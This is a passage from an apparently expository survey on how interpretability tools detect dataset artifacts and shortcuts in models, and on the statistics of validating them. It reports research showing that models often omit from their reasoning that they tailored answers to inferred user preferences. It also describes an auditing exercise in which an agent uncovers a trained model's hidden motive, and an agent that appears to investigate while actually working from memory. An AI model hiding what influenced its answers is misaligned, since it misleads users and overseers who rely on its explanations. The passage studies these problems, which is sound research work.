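Whether a model discloses that it used a cue also depends on how it receives the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some prompts summarised the preference, and others included raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring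 their answer when they had to infer the preference, and when the information came from a tool instead of the user's message. An answer can match one of two possible preferences by coincidence, so the cue may not have influenced some of the answers in which the model didn't mention tailoring. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without the cue.

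This is discouraging for using a model's reasoning to find dataset artifacts, which the prompt doesn't state. A model fine-tuned on MNLI learns to associate negation with contradiction from thousands of examples, and that association may be even less likely to appear in its reasoning than a black square in the prompt. None of these experiments tests that directly.

Behavioural tests can find influences that a model's explanations leave out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search. Like UNMASK, its pipeline has a language model propose factors and tests them with counterfactual edits. It compares the tested model's decisions on two versions of each input, one with more of the factor and one with less. It reports a factor if the difference is statistically significant and the tested model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision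 changes.

In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, the pipeline detected biases that researchers had already found by hand, including gender and race bias, and reported new ones, such as bias related to Spanish fluency. The effects were often small. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net of about 92 decisions in 2,500 pairs. A person reading explanations one at a time would probably not notice such a small difference, even if each explanation were accurate. The study didn't compare the pipeline with tools that look inside the models.

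Researchers can still use such tools to study how a model reaches its answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. When asked for its method, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also used a shortcut, similar to a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Testing the answer alone could not distinguish the two methods, because both give 95.

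## What does recovering known artifacts say about finding unknown ones?

Researchers test tools on documented artifacts partly because they hope the same tools will expose problems that nobody has documented. They can't test this hope directly. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the correlations that people want to find in natural datasets are "by definition, unknown", so there is no answer key. Getting from known artifacts to unknown ones takes an argument with three premises:

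1. The tool recovers known artifacts.
2. Unknown problems resemble known artifacts in the respects that affect recovery.
3. The people using the tool will look in the right place.

If all three premises are true, the tool should find unknown problems. A benchmark score is evidence only for premise 1, and often weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a tool finds ten out of ten known artifacts. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of ten successes in a row is (1 − m)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

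(1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A tool that misses 26% of artifacts would still find all ten in a test set about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, the tool would have to find 59 artifacts without a miss, and studies of text models tend to reuse the same few cases.

The calculation also assumes that the ten artifacts are independent. The ten MNLI patterns that UNMASK found reflect roughly three artifacts (shared words, negation and length), and with three out of three recovered, the bound is 63%. Above all, the bound applies to unknown artifacts only if they come from the same population as the known ones.

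A count of successes also leaves out false alarms, which matter much more in an open search. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate cues and the model uses 5% of them. A tool that flags 80% of the cues the model uses and 20% of those it doesn't will flag 40 of the 50 used cues and 190 of the 950 unused ones. Only 40 of its 230 flags, or 17%, are right. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2% would raise this to 68%. A test on one artifact that the model is known to use measures the 80% detection rate but not the false alarm rate.

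Examples of discoveries have the same limitation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how the concepts inside an image classifier influence one another and uses the map to search automatically for spurious correlations, giving freight cars and hummingbirds as examples. Measuring what share of the correlations it flags are spurious would require checking all of them, including the uninteresting ones.

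*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to an open search. The researchers added texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian and emoticons, to a corpus of 10,000 texts, then listed pairs of SAE features that often occur together but have unrelated meanings. The list included the planted combinations, which made up a larger share of it when the researchers planted more texts. A language model that read the corpus in batches of 1,000 texts generally found each combination at least once, but not reliably. The other pairs on the list may also be real correlations. However, the researchers used keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji" to find the relevant pairs, and someone who didn't know what had been planted would have to read the whole list.

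### A discovery as its own test

Premise 1 can also look stronger than it is when researchers validate a method using an artifact that the same method found. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make heat maps of its decisions. For some horse pictures, the maps highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures have this tag.

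The same paper introduces SpRAy, which makes LRP heat maps for a whole class of images and groups the similar ones. For horses, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that SpRAy "easily finds" the tag. This is weak evidence that SpRAy can find artifacts in general. The same kind of heat map it uses had already revealed the tag, so the test could not have included an artifact that LRP misses.

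Confirming that the classifier relies on the tag makes the tag valid ground truth, but testing the method on it is still circular because the method has already succeeded on this case. The tag would be a fairer test for a tool that works differently, such as training-data attribution.

### Has the agent read the paper?

An automated agent can recover a documented artifact without learning anything from the model it is supposed to investigate. The language model behind the agent was probably trained on text about Waterbirds and MNLI, so it may recall from memory that the artifact is the background in Waterbirds and negation in MNLI.

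In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this problem in circuit analysis. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on language model components and described what each one does, then compared its descriptions with published analyses of six circuits. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

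The agent did fairly well, and its approximately 14 tool calls per component looked like a real investigation. But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the components and their functions without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had never said that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, and some of its answers were wrong. Any of these facts might have convinced a researcher that the agent was not working from memory. For some other tasks, Claude didn't explicitly recall a paper but could still guess plausible functions.

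Haklay and colleagues then mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. The drop shows that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. The results below that level are ambiguous, because the agent could have been relying on memory or detecting the real pattern despite the shuffling.

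UNMASK has a similar problem. Ravuru and Srivastava say that it "independently rediscovers" the overlap and negation biases in MNLI. They hid the labels from the language model that proposed the patterns, but they couldn't remove anything about MNLI that was already in its training data, so the claim of discovery is in doubt. This doesn't affect the evidence that BERT relies on these patterns, because BERT's output on an edited sentence doesn't depend on what the other model was trained on.

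A control model would better test whether an agent discovers an artifact or recalls it from the literature. A researcher could train one classifier on the usual Waterbirds images and another on a version where the background is uninformative but a slight colour tint predicts the label. After verifying what each classifier relies on, the researcher would give both to the agent without identifying them. An agent that repeats the literature would name the background both times. Asking the agent to guess before it has access to either classifier would show how much it can get right from memory.

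Another option is to choose a language model with no prior knowledge of the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for an auditing exercise in which an agent had to work out the hidden motive of a specially trained model. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it had no knowledge of the paper that describes the exercise.

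Memory of documented artifacts can still be useful in practice. An agent that has read about hospital markers may rightly suspect them in a new collection of X-rays. But this memory will help least with a problem unlike any in the literature.

### Which artifacts enter the literature?

Premise 2 is the hardest to defend, because somebody has to notice an artifact before it can become a test case. Researchers found the artifacts in NLI data with word counts and hypothesis-only baselines, and the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's X-rays by looking through the images. Lee and colleagues write that such problems are "often discovered manually by chance or intuition". These methods could all miss an artifact that has no telltale word, depends on both sentences or is invisible to the eye, and an interpretability tool might miss it for the same reasons.

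This selection effect can be large. Suppose researchers have documented 40 of 50 easy artifacts but only 5 of 50 hard ones, and a tool finds 90% of easy artifacts and 20% of hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Tool finds | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 40 | 5 | 36 + 1 = 37 | 82% |
| Undocumented | 10 | 45 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 33% |

The tool recovers easy artifacts at the same rate in both rows, and the same is true of hard ones. Its overall rate falls from 82% to 33% only because people had already found most of the easy artifacts.

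In Zhou and colleagues' tests with planted cues, recovery varied with the kind of artifact. On average, SHAP assigned 82% of its importance to watermarked regions that covered 31% of the image, or 2.6 times the share expected by chance. For blurring, it assigned 47% to regions that covered 36%, only 1.3 times chance. Someone who had tested SHAP only on watermarks would have greatly overestimated how well it detects blurring.

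*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* certifies detectors on known shortcuts, then runs them on real COVID-19 X-ray datasets to look for unknown ones. If a detector separates positive from negative images significantly better than chance, the dataset has the corresponding shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is useful evidence about sharpness and contrast, but the three datasets could still contain kinds of shortcuts that no detector was built for, just as UNMASK misses any pattern that a line of code can't express.

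A tool may also be better at finding unknown artifacts than its results on known ones suggest. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts and still be powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. For example, a classifier trained on gender labels may detect gender better than any SAE feature does, but someone must first think of gender and supply the labels. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labels. So a low score on a benchmark that supplies the concept is weak evidence that an SAE would be useless when nobody knows the concept in advance. Someone would still need to check each discovery.

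### Looking in the right place

People who don't know about an artifact often fail to recognise it in an explanation, so premise 3 can't be taken for granted either. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a neural network on the PASCAL VOC photographs, padding them at the edges because the network accepts only square images. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it. The researchers had inspected individual heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They found it with SpRAy, which showed that the heat maps for aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output.

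Sometimes the user also has to choose the right way to represent the input. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a program that detects faulty products by measuring how far a photograph is from its nearest neighbours among pictures of intact ones. Heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but also some irrelevant background. The researchers found the reason only when they split the importance scores by spatial frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes. Much of the background's contribution came from very fine detail.

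They confirmed this by having the program shrink images with a smoother method that removes fine detail. The share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. A user would hardly have expected worse results, because the image quality had improved.

Whether an SAE reveals a problem depends partly on its training data. The model in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing exercise had learned from invented documents about biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Earlier auditing agents had succeeded when their SAE's training data included those documents and failed when it didn't. When a problem is unknown, nobody can check in advance that the SAE's training data covers the relevant concept.

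### Why failure is more informative than success

Suppose that tools that can find subtle artifacts also find an obvious planted cue 95% of the time, and that tools that cannot find subtle artifacts still find the cue 80% of the time. A researcher starts out thinking that a new tool is equally likely to be either kind. If the tool finds the cue, the probability that it can find subtle artifacts rises only slightly, from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%. If it misses the cue, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

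Failing an easy test is therefore strong evidence against a tool, provided the model relies on the cue and the researcher has used reasonable settings. Integrated gradients, for example, did much better on BERT when the baseline was a mask token rather than zeros. Passing an easy test is little evidence that a tool can find harder artifacts.

Defenders of a tool that fails may also reply that natural cues can be easier to find than planted ones, which is plausible for some tools. A network trained on ordinary photographs probably already represents water, and an image labeller has a word for it, but both may lack an equivalent for a coloured square or an invented word. Natural cues also tend to leave several traces, as the hospital does in the chest X-rays. This helps a heat map but not a tool that removes one region at a time.

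How easy a cue is thus depends on the tool, and the asymmetry holds only if the tool can find the planted cue more easily than the artifacts it is meant to find. Suppose a concept-based method misses a coloured square, and the defence is that the network has no concept for it. Researchers can test this defence by pasting an everyday object into the same corner. The method should do better with the object, and the defence fails if the method misses it too.

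### Problems that nobody had documented

Some tools have nevertheless found real problems that were new, or at least new for the model being tested. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' finding about punctuation marks and SAIA's finding about crosswalks are modest examples. Each discovery still needs independent confirmation, because SAIA also reported a cue for wine glasses that barely affected CLIP's scores on real photographs.

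The tag in the horse pictures had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset. A heat map that highlights it is weak evidence by itself, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues' watermark experiment showed. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that a picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs, so the edit had not spoiled the pictures.

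DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their training data, like that of several published systems, combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause.

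Heat maps often highlighted the markers for the patient's left and right side, the edges of the image, and the shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It frequently added or removed markers and changed the image borders, which suggested that the patients' position differed between the sources.

To confirm that the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images, which changed the networks' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The finding about markers was only partly new, because Zech and colleagues had already reported them for pneumonia, but the effect of the patient's position was less expected. Testing at new hospitals would not have exposed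 every shortcut, since some differences in position also existed in the external data.

In a more recent case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, investigated this before releasing the model. One message that received a Russian answer mentioned drinking vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Several words before "vodka", the output of an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, already referred to Russian, and an SAE feature for Russia became active.

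Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the same behaviour with a natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. The texts suggested that Claude's activations persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This fits the definition of a dataset artifact because traces of translation predicted the answer's language in the training data but shouldn't do so in the task.

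The matching data is important because the texts can't be trusted on their own. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that started from entirely implausible statements. It learned to reconstruct activations almost as well as the ordinary version, yet 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. Finding the malformed examples confirmed a specific prediction without relying on the texts being true. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stopped, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report doing this. People had also noticed the odd answers before they used the tool, so it helped them explain a known problem rather than discover an unknown one.
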